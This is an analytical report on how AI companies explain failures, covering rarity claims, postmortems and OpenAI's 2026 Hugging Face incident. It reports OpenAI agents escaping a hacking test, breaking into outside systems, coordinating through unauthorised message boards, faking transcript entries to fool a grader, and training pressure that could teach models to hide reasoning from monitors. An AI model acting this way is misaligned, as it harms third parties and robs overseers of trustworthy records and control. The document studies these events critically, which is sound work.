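Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five questions, a third of the length at which it had reported trouble. This kept people from reaching the failure but did not fix the model. After many users asked for longer chats, Microsoft first raised the limit to six. By September 2023 it was 30, and the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. But usage under a limit is a poor guide to how long people would talk without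 one, because by then they may have lost interest in long chats or become used to starting again.

### Google's odd searches

In May 2024, Google responded to complaints that its summaries had recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. It said many of the shared screenshots were fake and the real errors were generally for uncommon queries. Before the screenshots spread, it wrote, "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat.

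It is plausible that few people search about eating rocks, but less so that few search about pizza, since people who cook do wonder how to keep the cheese on. Searches that are each rare can also add up to a large number, and Google itself mentioned the "many novel searches" that came with millions of users.

The rate of one in 7 million also did not cover the main complaint, which was inaccuracy. It measured prohibited content, and a summary can be wrong without being harmful or obscene. Google said only that its summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, and gave no accuracy figure for either.

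Although Google called the failures rare, it made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and fewer summaries where they had not proved helpful. The share of searches with a summary fell from 27% to 11%, according to figures from the search marketing firm BrightEdge in Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*. Use of the feature has since grown, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*, so Google would need a much lower failure rate than in 2024 just to keep the number of failures constant.

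### OpenAI's long conversations

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described a related failure, missing signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as "rare".

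OpenAI did not publish what share of conversations are long, so outsiders cannot check its suggestion that long ones are not "common". The share among people in crisis would be more useful. Someone who confides in a chatbot for hours every night is probably more likely than the average user to be lonely or unwell, and if so, the safeguards were weakest for the people who most needed them. The general problem was also foreseeable, since Microsoft had said publicly two and a half years earlier that long chats could confuse its model.

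Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI continued to allow long conversations and tried to make them safer. It added reminders to take breaks and, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, promised to send some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It also estimated that unsatisfactory responses in several areas of mental health had fallen by 65% to 80%.

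These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI defined what counted as satisfactory, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In a later post about further safeguards, OpenAI still described recognising risks that emerge gradually as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### When a rarity claim is informative

A claim that a failure is rare is most useful when readers can use it to estimate how many failures occurred. To do that, they need to know what the company counted as a failure, what total it divided by, and how many uses there were. OpenAI's distress figures come close, because readers can multiply them by a published number of users. Microsoft's phrase "most of you" contains no number, so readers can't do the same calculation.

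Companies should also report the rate separately for the people most exposed. Gwennap divided Pentium owners into office workers, engineers and mathematicians, which helped customers more than either Intel's estimate of 27,000 years between errors or IBM's of 24 days. For a chatbot, this would mean separate rates for long conversations, teenagers and people who mention self-harm.

The reliability of a reported rate also depends on how the company measured it. A company that was measuring a failure before the public heard of it can estimate its rate from ordinary use. A company that learned of the failure from a viral screenshot or a lawsuit may be counting only the cases that reached it. Rare events are also hard to measure. OpenAI pointed out that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

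A numerical rate is also a forecast, so later events can count against it. Suppose a developer says its agent deletes files by mistake once in a million sessions, and customers run 100,000 sessions a day. At that rate, they should expect an average of one deletion every ten days. If the developer is right and the deletions are independent, the chance of three or more in the first week is only about 3%, so three would be good reason to doubt the rate. At Yakima, AECL had a much stronger reason to doubt its own rate, but it doubted the hospital instead.

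## Postmortems in which the developer takes the blame

Some AI developers now accept responsibility for a failure in a postmortem, a written analysis of the incident with a timeline, causes and planned fixes. They borrowed the format from the engineers who run large online services. A postmortem can give the public more to check than a claim that the failure was rare, which offers at most a number.

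### The blameless format

Those engineers practise site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed in the 2000s. After a serious outage, they write down what happened and when, whom it affected and how badly, what contributed to it, and why tests and alarms did not catch the problem sooner. They end with a list of fixes, each with an owner and a due date, because teams tend to put off unassigned repairs to work on new features.

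Postmortems are usually "blameless", meaning that the writers assume their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why a sensible action led to an outage. This is mainly because engineers who expect punishment will leave out details that nobody else knows.

Suppose an engineer loaded the wrong settings into the pharmacy chatbot. In a blameless postmortem, her colleagues would leave out her name but record that the release tool accepted the settings without a second person's approval. This account would still hold the company responsible, since it chose the tool and could have required the approval. Writing only that "a configuration error occurred" would protect the company too, and readers wouldn't know what to fix.

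Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, which Willison quotes at length, is a good model for such postmortems. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the software that checks customers' requests against their quotas. It carefully released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The software could not handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region.

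Google also admitted that the code lacked two ordinary precautions, proper error handling and a feature flag, which lets engineers turn new code on gradually. The postmortem explains why a cautious rollout failed to help. Public postmortems seldom include the owners and due dates for follow-up work, which companies keep in their internal copies.

### Why safety researchers distrust root causes

The outage had no single cause. If the policy had contained no blank fields, or the code had handled them, nothing would have crashed. If the database had copied the policy slowly, perhaps only one region would have crashed. An investigator who stops at the blank fields will tell staff to fill in policies properly. Investigating further may raise the question of why Google releases code gradually but policies instantly.

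The physician Richard Cook argued in a 1998 essay, *How Complex Systems Fail*, that it is fundamentally wrong to attribute an accident to a root cause. Complex systems have many defences, so a serious accident usually needs several small faults to coincide, none of them sufficient alone. Cook thought people look for root causes because they want something specific to blame. Investigators also tend to stop when they reach a cause they know how to fix, or one their employer is willing to admit.

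A company can hide an executive's bad decision by listing it among many software bugs. It therefore helps to check whether the causes in an AI developer's postmortem include any choice the company could have made differently.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI admitted more in its second account of the flattery problem than in its first. On 29 April 2025, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in training. Three days later, it said that the decision to launch despite its expert testers' doubts was also a mistake.

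The longer account also explains how the training probably went wrong. During training, a model's answers receive scores, called reward signals, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, much as Cook would have expected.

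Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody flagged it explicitly in the hands-on tests. The testers were uneasy, but OpenAI missed this warning and gave more weight to the reassuring results of its small trial with users. It judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the fault.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy and try some models on volunteers before launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

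OpenAI kept its promise about testing at its next major launch. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included results from a sycophancy test on which the standard model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). There is much less public evidence about whether OpenAI now lets testers' doubts override good test results, since a company rarely announces that it has delayed a minor update.

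### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were getting worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that deliver the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters into some answers, and the third sometimes made a model choose worse words.

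Anthropic gave several measures of the damage, which is useful because they differ widely. In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the period. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

Anthropic missed the warning in users' complaints. By late August, developers had been widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic disclosed the first two bugs on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates. One of the bugs had begun on 5 August.

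In explaining the delay, Anthropic said that its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations where the bugs appeared. User complaints are also an unreliable signal. When users made similar complaints in August 2024, an Anthropic employee quoted by Willison replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues.

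Anthropic was less forthcoming about its decisions. It attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" and denied a popular rumour that it reduced quality when demand was high. It came closest to naming a decision when it discussed running Claude on three types of chip, which means engineers have to check every change on all three, but it presented this as a complication. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether the flexibility of using several chips was "truly worth the hit".

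The third bug also shows the danger of wrongly believing that a root cause has been fixed. Engineers had noticed a related fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates their code for the chip.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. According to InfoQ, the programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company's example test for the compiler bug only printed the results, so a person would still have had to notice that they were wrong.

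### Claude Code in spring 2026

About six months later, users were complaining about Claude again. Anthropic named three changes to Claude Code in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Each change had affected different users at different times.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results only slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users soon said that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to complaints on the forum Hacker News by pointing people to their settings. Most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff", admitting a bad decision as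 clearly as OpenAI had.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every later step. Claude therefore continued working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and staff who used the product themselves. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", though programmers presumably often take breaks of an hour or more.

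On 16 April Anthropic instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. One test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The missed warning again came from users. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Users had offered a lot of evidence by then, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) mentions an independent audit of 6,852 session files. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, agreed that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

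In a discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one user asked why the "quality evaluations in more places" that Anthropic had promised in September had not caught these faults. They were missed partly because the September bugs were in the systems that run the models, while the April faults were in the product built around them. Anthropic said it could immediately confirm that the underlying systems were unaffected, so the new checks may have worked where it had installed them. But Anthropic could presumably have run the test that revealed the 3% drop before 16 April, so it kept its September promise only partly at best.

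This time Anthropic made more specific promises. It said it would run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, have more staff use the exact version customers use, and introduce risky changes gradually. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that the agent could carry on by itself if it asked a question and the user did not reply. The release notes did not mention the change, and some users had relied on these questions as a safety check. Anthropic turned the behaviour off by default. Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, then wrote on Hacker News that "this was my change", apologised, and said it should have been optional from the start and in the release notes.

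The engineer said internal feedback on the change had been good, so the company had again relied on staff whose habits differed from its customers'. The company's promises about testing did not clearly cover this kind of change, but making it without notice went against its stated aim of explaining product decisions. In March, it had at least told users inside the product about the change to the default setting.

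Several people in the discussion appreciated a frank reply from the engineer responsible. Others pointed out that the reply was the opposite of a blameless postmortem, since one engineer had accepted responsibility for a process that let the change through. One asked whether anyone had reviewed the change, and another suspected that large companies like to have a "fall guy". The engineer may simply have been honest, but he didn't say in his apology whether anyone had reviewed the change.

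### Training on reasoning that was supposed to be private

OpenAI's other postmortem concerns a failure that users could not have noticed. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs that a model plans to cheat or cause harm. If training penalises a model for its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without behaving any better.

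OpenAI therefore aims not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally applied some such pressure, because the automated graders that scored certain models' work during training could also read the reasoning. One affected model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

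The best outside assessment is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of the investigation. OpenAI discovered the accidental grading of chains of thought (CoT) when it built a tool to detect it and scanned its past training. So it had previously relied on a rule without automatically checking that staff followed it. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts.

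OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of how easily a monitor can read their reasoning had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got a similar result, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to hide troubling thoughts, such as a wish for power. If a model expressed such a wish in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those, the average scores would barely change, but the model could still learn to stop expressing it.

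In that scenario, the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount in most published experiments. The correct figure weakens that argument somewhat, but how much depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive.

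OpenAI (2026) wrote on X that training involves "many technical and social processes", and did not blame a particular decision. It promised faster detection, better safeguards, tougher tests and clearer internal guidance. The error was evidently easy to make, since Anthropic had also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI also promised to publish results on how easily its models' reasoning can be monitored, for as long as it relies on that monitoring for safety. It did so in its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, which has several pages on the subject. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether accidental grading has stopped.

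### What the developers left out

| Postmortem | What the developer included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flattery (May 2025) | Day-by-day timeline; likely training causes; testers' doubts; the decision to launch | How many people received harmful replies; examples of them; deadlines for fixes |
| Anthropic, infrastructure (September 2025) | Dates and models for each bug; share of requests affected; why tests missed the bugs | What the faulty answers cost users; deadlines for fixes |
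| Anthropic, Claude Code (April 2026) | Dates of each change and its reversal; the exact instruction that hurt quality; why reviews missed the memory bug | Share of users or sessions affected; deadlines for most fixes |
| OpenAI, graded reasoning (May 2026) | How it found the error; share of training affected; tests for damage | Total amount of training; evidence for some of its reassurances |

Follow-through is hard to judge because the promises had no deadlines. If Anthropic had promised in September to test every change to Claude Code by January, the faults in March would have meant that it had either broken the promise or kept it without preventing the faults. Because Anthropic gave no date, it could still have been working on the tests in March.

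Redwood Research suggests three ways to treat what a company leaves out. Readers can assume that the missing facts would support the company, ignore any claim it has not backed up, or assume that it chose its facts to persuade them. Redwood Research found OpenAI's account of the graded reasoning very reasonable on the first approach, a bit worse on the second, and "absolutely not convincing" on the third. OpenAI had already added answers to the reviewers' most important questions, so the review also improved the document.

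### Faulty products and injured people

Both of Anthropic's postmortems are about product quality, and the graded reasoning isn't known to have hurt anyone. The flattery case posed a clearer risk to users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, it replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI's postmortem acknowledged risks to mental health, but only in general terms, and was mostly about how the company tests and launches models.

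OpenAI has published nothing as detailed about the death of Adam Raine, and its most specific account was its court filing. In its August 2025 post about long conversations, OpenAI did not give a timeline of his case, say what its monitoring had flagged, or name a decision it regretted.

Legal exposure is a plausible reason. Admitting that a default setting was wrong might cost a company some refunds, but an admission about a death could help decide a lawsuit. Lawyers also influence safety publications when nobody has been hurt. METR, which tests AI models, noted that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. None of METR's other published reports had this condition, which may have had more to do with protecting trade secrets than with liability.

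Aviation offers some support for the legal explanation. The US accident investigation agency publishes long, specific reports on fatal crashes, and federal law bars those reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But the agency does not build aircraft, so it would have little to fear from candour even without this protection.

A company might also write less about an injury for other reasons. A person's death is harder to explain than a software bug because engineers can't replay it, and it usually has causes outside the product. A full account might also expose private conversations. And software customers have expected postmortems after outages for years, but families don't have a similar custom they can cite when they ask for one.

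There are too few cases to say how much each reason matters. The graded reasoning case does show that a developer will sometimes write in detail about a safety failure. An identifiable victim seems to discourage detail more than the subject of safety itself does. The next section covers another detailed account of a safety failure, OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

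### Candour as publicity

A candid postmortem can also be good for business. The agency Winsome Marketing praised Anthropic's 2025 postmortem as "engineering transparency" and asked when OpenAI or Google had last done the same. An OpenAI employee congratulated the people who wrote it. After OpenAI disclosed the graded reasoning, its president, Greg Brockman (2026), called the analysis "extremely interesting work from our alignment team", which made a training error sound like a research success.

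Anthropic used its April postmortem to promote its products a little. It reported that its newest model, Opus 4.7, could find the memory bug when given enough of the code, while the previous model could not, and it promised customers an improved code review tool. Anthropic published the postmortem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and one user quoted by Fortune thought the timing was deliberate.

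Three of the four postmortems also came after users had complained loudly, when silence would have hurt the developers. The postmortem on graded reasoning is harder to explain as damage control, because OpenAI found the error itself and outsiders could not have seen it. OpenAI's tests had found no serious damage, though, so it had good news to publish alongside the bad, and it might have been slower to disclose the error otherwise.

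Even so, a company that writes a postmortem for publicity gives its critics written promises to cite. The user who asked about Anthropic's "quality evaluations in more places" could do so only because the company had promised them in writing. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, praised the April postmortem for its specific commitments, but quoted a commentator who said that developers most value being told about a problem while it is happening. A company gets less credit for that, because it has to admit that something may be wrong before it can announce a fix. In September 2025 Anthropic posted status updates more than a week before its postmortem, but in spring 2026 many users were told about their settings for weeks.

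## How OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI explained the incident several times over the following weeks. Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers also published accounts, so readers can check OpenAI's first explanation more closely than most such explanations.

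### The first accounts

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, shut the attacker out and reported it to the police. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack over a weekend, in many thousands of actions, but it did not know whose model it was. It also apologised to its users for any disruption.

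Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. In the headline, OpenAI wrote that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", but did not mention that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and stressed that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It included a chart of how well recent models perform in long hacking exercises, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its own models. It did not apologise. Much of this is success framing, and the post mixes a warning with an advertisement, as Anthropic's espionage report does. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

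The post was better than its headline, because in it OpenAI wrote that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during tests and its internal monitoring, and announced controls that would slow its research. OpenAI also published the post within about a day of linking its models to the attack, although it probably could not have stayed silent for long. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence when the two companies compared notes on 20 July, as OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report.

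The word "partner" had some basis, since Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a friendly quotation for the post. But on 25 July he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating.

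OpenAI added to its post on 28 and 29 July. It now described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the break-in at Hugging Face.

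In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed two facts missing from the July post and its updates. The agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) had communicated through an improvised message board, and agents had used such boards during training since May. Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

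### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's July post described the break-in at Hugging Face and immediately afterwards said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published on 26 August, gives a fuller sequence of events.

| Date | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
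| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
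| 17 July | They had learned of Hugging Face's notice | They asked Hugging Face, as its customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | They told Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

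The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to discover the break-in eight days after it began and three days after Hugging Face had published a notice. The alert came from the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Staff discovered the Hugging Face break-in by working back from that later intrusion.

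The July sentence is defensible only if "this anomalous activity" means the intrusion into OpenAI's network. In the same post, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's side, so a careful reader could have inferred that Hugging Face noticed first. But the post gave no dates for OpenAI's discovery and did not mention the 17 July request, which shows that OpenAI then thought it might be a victim.

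The earlier entries in the table matter more for judging how the company handles hazards. When staff rebuilt the software service in early July, they also wiped the message board, apparently without the leaders in charge knowing it existed. Hacking tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave each other messages. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about but missed the behaviour that exploited it. Eight days before the leaders dealt with the outage, OpenAI's own responders had identified the board and the test the agents came from.

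### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published two documents about these warnings on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the same signals "should have triggered" one.

OpenAI admits only that an earlier response was possible when it writes "could", but accepts that staff ought to have made one when it writes "should". It is also franker elsewhere in the blog post, where it named weak escalation as a contributing cause, called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". The difference may come from legal caution, since lawyers, assisted by outside experts, worked closely on the investigation, or it may be an accident of drafting. Either way, a researcher who coded only the report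 would find less acceptance of responsibility than one who coded only the blog post.

Both documents attributed more of the incident to OpenAI itself than its July account had. In July, OpenAI mostly blamed the models' skill, their fixation on the test and an unknown flaw in another firm's software. In August, it added how it had trained the models, its failure to use its usual safeguards in internal tests, and how it had handled early warnings. In Weiner's terms, OpenAI had shifted from citing causes partly outside its control to citing causes it could have changed.

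OpenAI gave no reason for the advice on 27 June, which was the clearest missed chance to stop the agents. The critical review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* faults the technical report for quoting none of the employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' reasoning word for word. The complaint about the models applies to the report but not to the blog post, which quotes the agents at length. The complaint about employees is fair, because the reason for the advice affects what OpenAI should fix. If on-call staff thought that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, OpenAI needs to change what it treats as normal, but if they feared delaying the research, the problem is a different one.

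At least OpenAI did not make its on-call staff a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who take the blame for a failure they had little control over. It promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. Under one new rule, staff who receive a very severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was real, so staff would have been expected to pause the activity under this rule if OpenAI had rated the alert as very severe.

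Another of OpenAI's reassurances is less convincing than the rule. OpenAI had not monitored the agents' chains of thought during the hacking test, but it wrote that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the claim probably overstates how well the monitor would detect a new one. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and they had already received one two weeks before the breach.

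### What the models were after

According to the July post, the models broke into Hugging Face to get "test solutions". On 26 August, METR published its outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gives a different main motive.

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a hidden code as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

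The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check. The agents could have submitted their codes and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI only partly adopted this correction. In its blog post, it explained that many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right code because of what they believed about the scorer, but in the technical report it still described the models as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. METR also hedged, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. Some agents probably did look for answers.

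The model's motive affects which fix makes sense. Hiding the answers better addresses a model that steals them, but if the model is trying to deceive its grader, the developer also has to protect the records it uses to supervise the model. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries. All the successful fakes that METR found were small and obvious experiments, and as far as METR could tell, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

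OpenAI reported these attempts but said none it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems inconsistent with the faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record, but METR guessed that any scorer checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the discrepancy.

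The July post also described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some gave out assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the group useful information. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI quoted one that called the hacking "clearly unethical". In August, OpenAI acknowledged that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to pursue whatever might help the group. A narrow focus on passing the test may explain how the incident began, but it does not describe what the agents later did.

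### An "outlier scenario"

In the technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that misled other models. This explanation treats the incident as an edge case, but the rest of the report gives reasons to doubt that.

The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

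OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. The messages had been a problem since May. OpenAI's review of one training run found that the more serious kinds of forbidden communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during training. METR added in a footnote that several researchers had told it that the models generally tended to create and use unauthorised message boards.

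Unsolved tasks, long running times and a shared service through which agents could leave messages may still rarely occur together, and OpenAI had found no other incident as severe. But OpenAI had chosen two of these conditions, at least in part, and knew or could have known about all three. It would have been more useful to report how many of its tests combined them.

OpenAI also reported that, in a later experiment, giving the models the instructions and tools it uses in ChatGPT made them more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. This result is relevant to customers, but it provides little evidence about the risk inside OpenAI, because the company turns off many of its safeguards when it measures what a model can do.

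### Six days on site

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but the company twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment and thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

However, the review covered only a small part of the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs that staff had noticed in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the reviewers could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, even though that date fell within the period.

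METR had included the question of whether bad behaviour was part of a wider pattern in an earlier proposal for such investigations, but that question was also out of scope. Nine days after the review appeared, the public learned of another message board.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general terms of the review. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that, apart from redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. One of the noted redactions concerned how the main model was trained and used.

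METR was unusually open about its incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. It said these concerns had affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the same point more bluntly in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. He said the reviewers' access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion and they wanted to stay in its "good graces". In the same article, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators get only a few days to read the logs.

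The review was also weaker because it relied on one of the two models involved in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers used about $400,000 of free credits to have them read by GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The figures for agents and messages are probably sound, because METR could check them in several ways. Its conclusions about motive depend more on the model's judgement, though researchers also read selected passages.

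Even so, the review improved the public record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for leaving out the instructions it had given the agents. METR, which had seen the instructions, reported that OpenAI had clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness. Without METR's account, readers might reasonably have suspected that OpenAI had told the agents to win by any means.

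### What OpenAI changed

Some of OpenAI's response was expensive, which makes it better evidence than a well-written apology. OpenAI shut down the research model, stopped training models derived from it, and blocked the hacking test. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its August report.

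OpenAI also tightened its controls on internet access and began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It started teaching models to stop safely when a task is broken. These measures address causes OpenAI had named, and several address causes it had left out in July. Outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word for them, because the METR review did not cover repairs.

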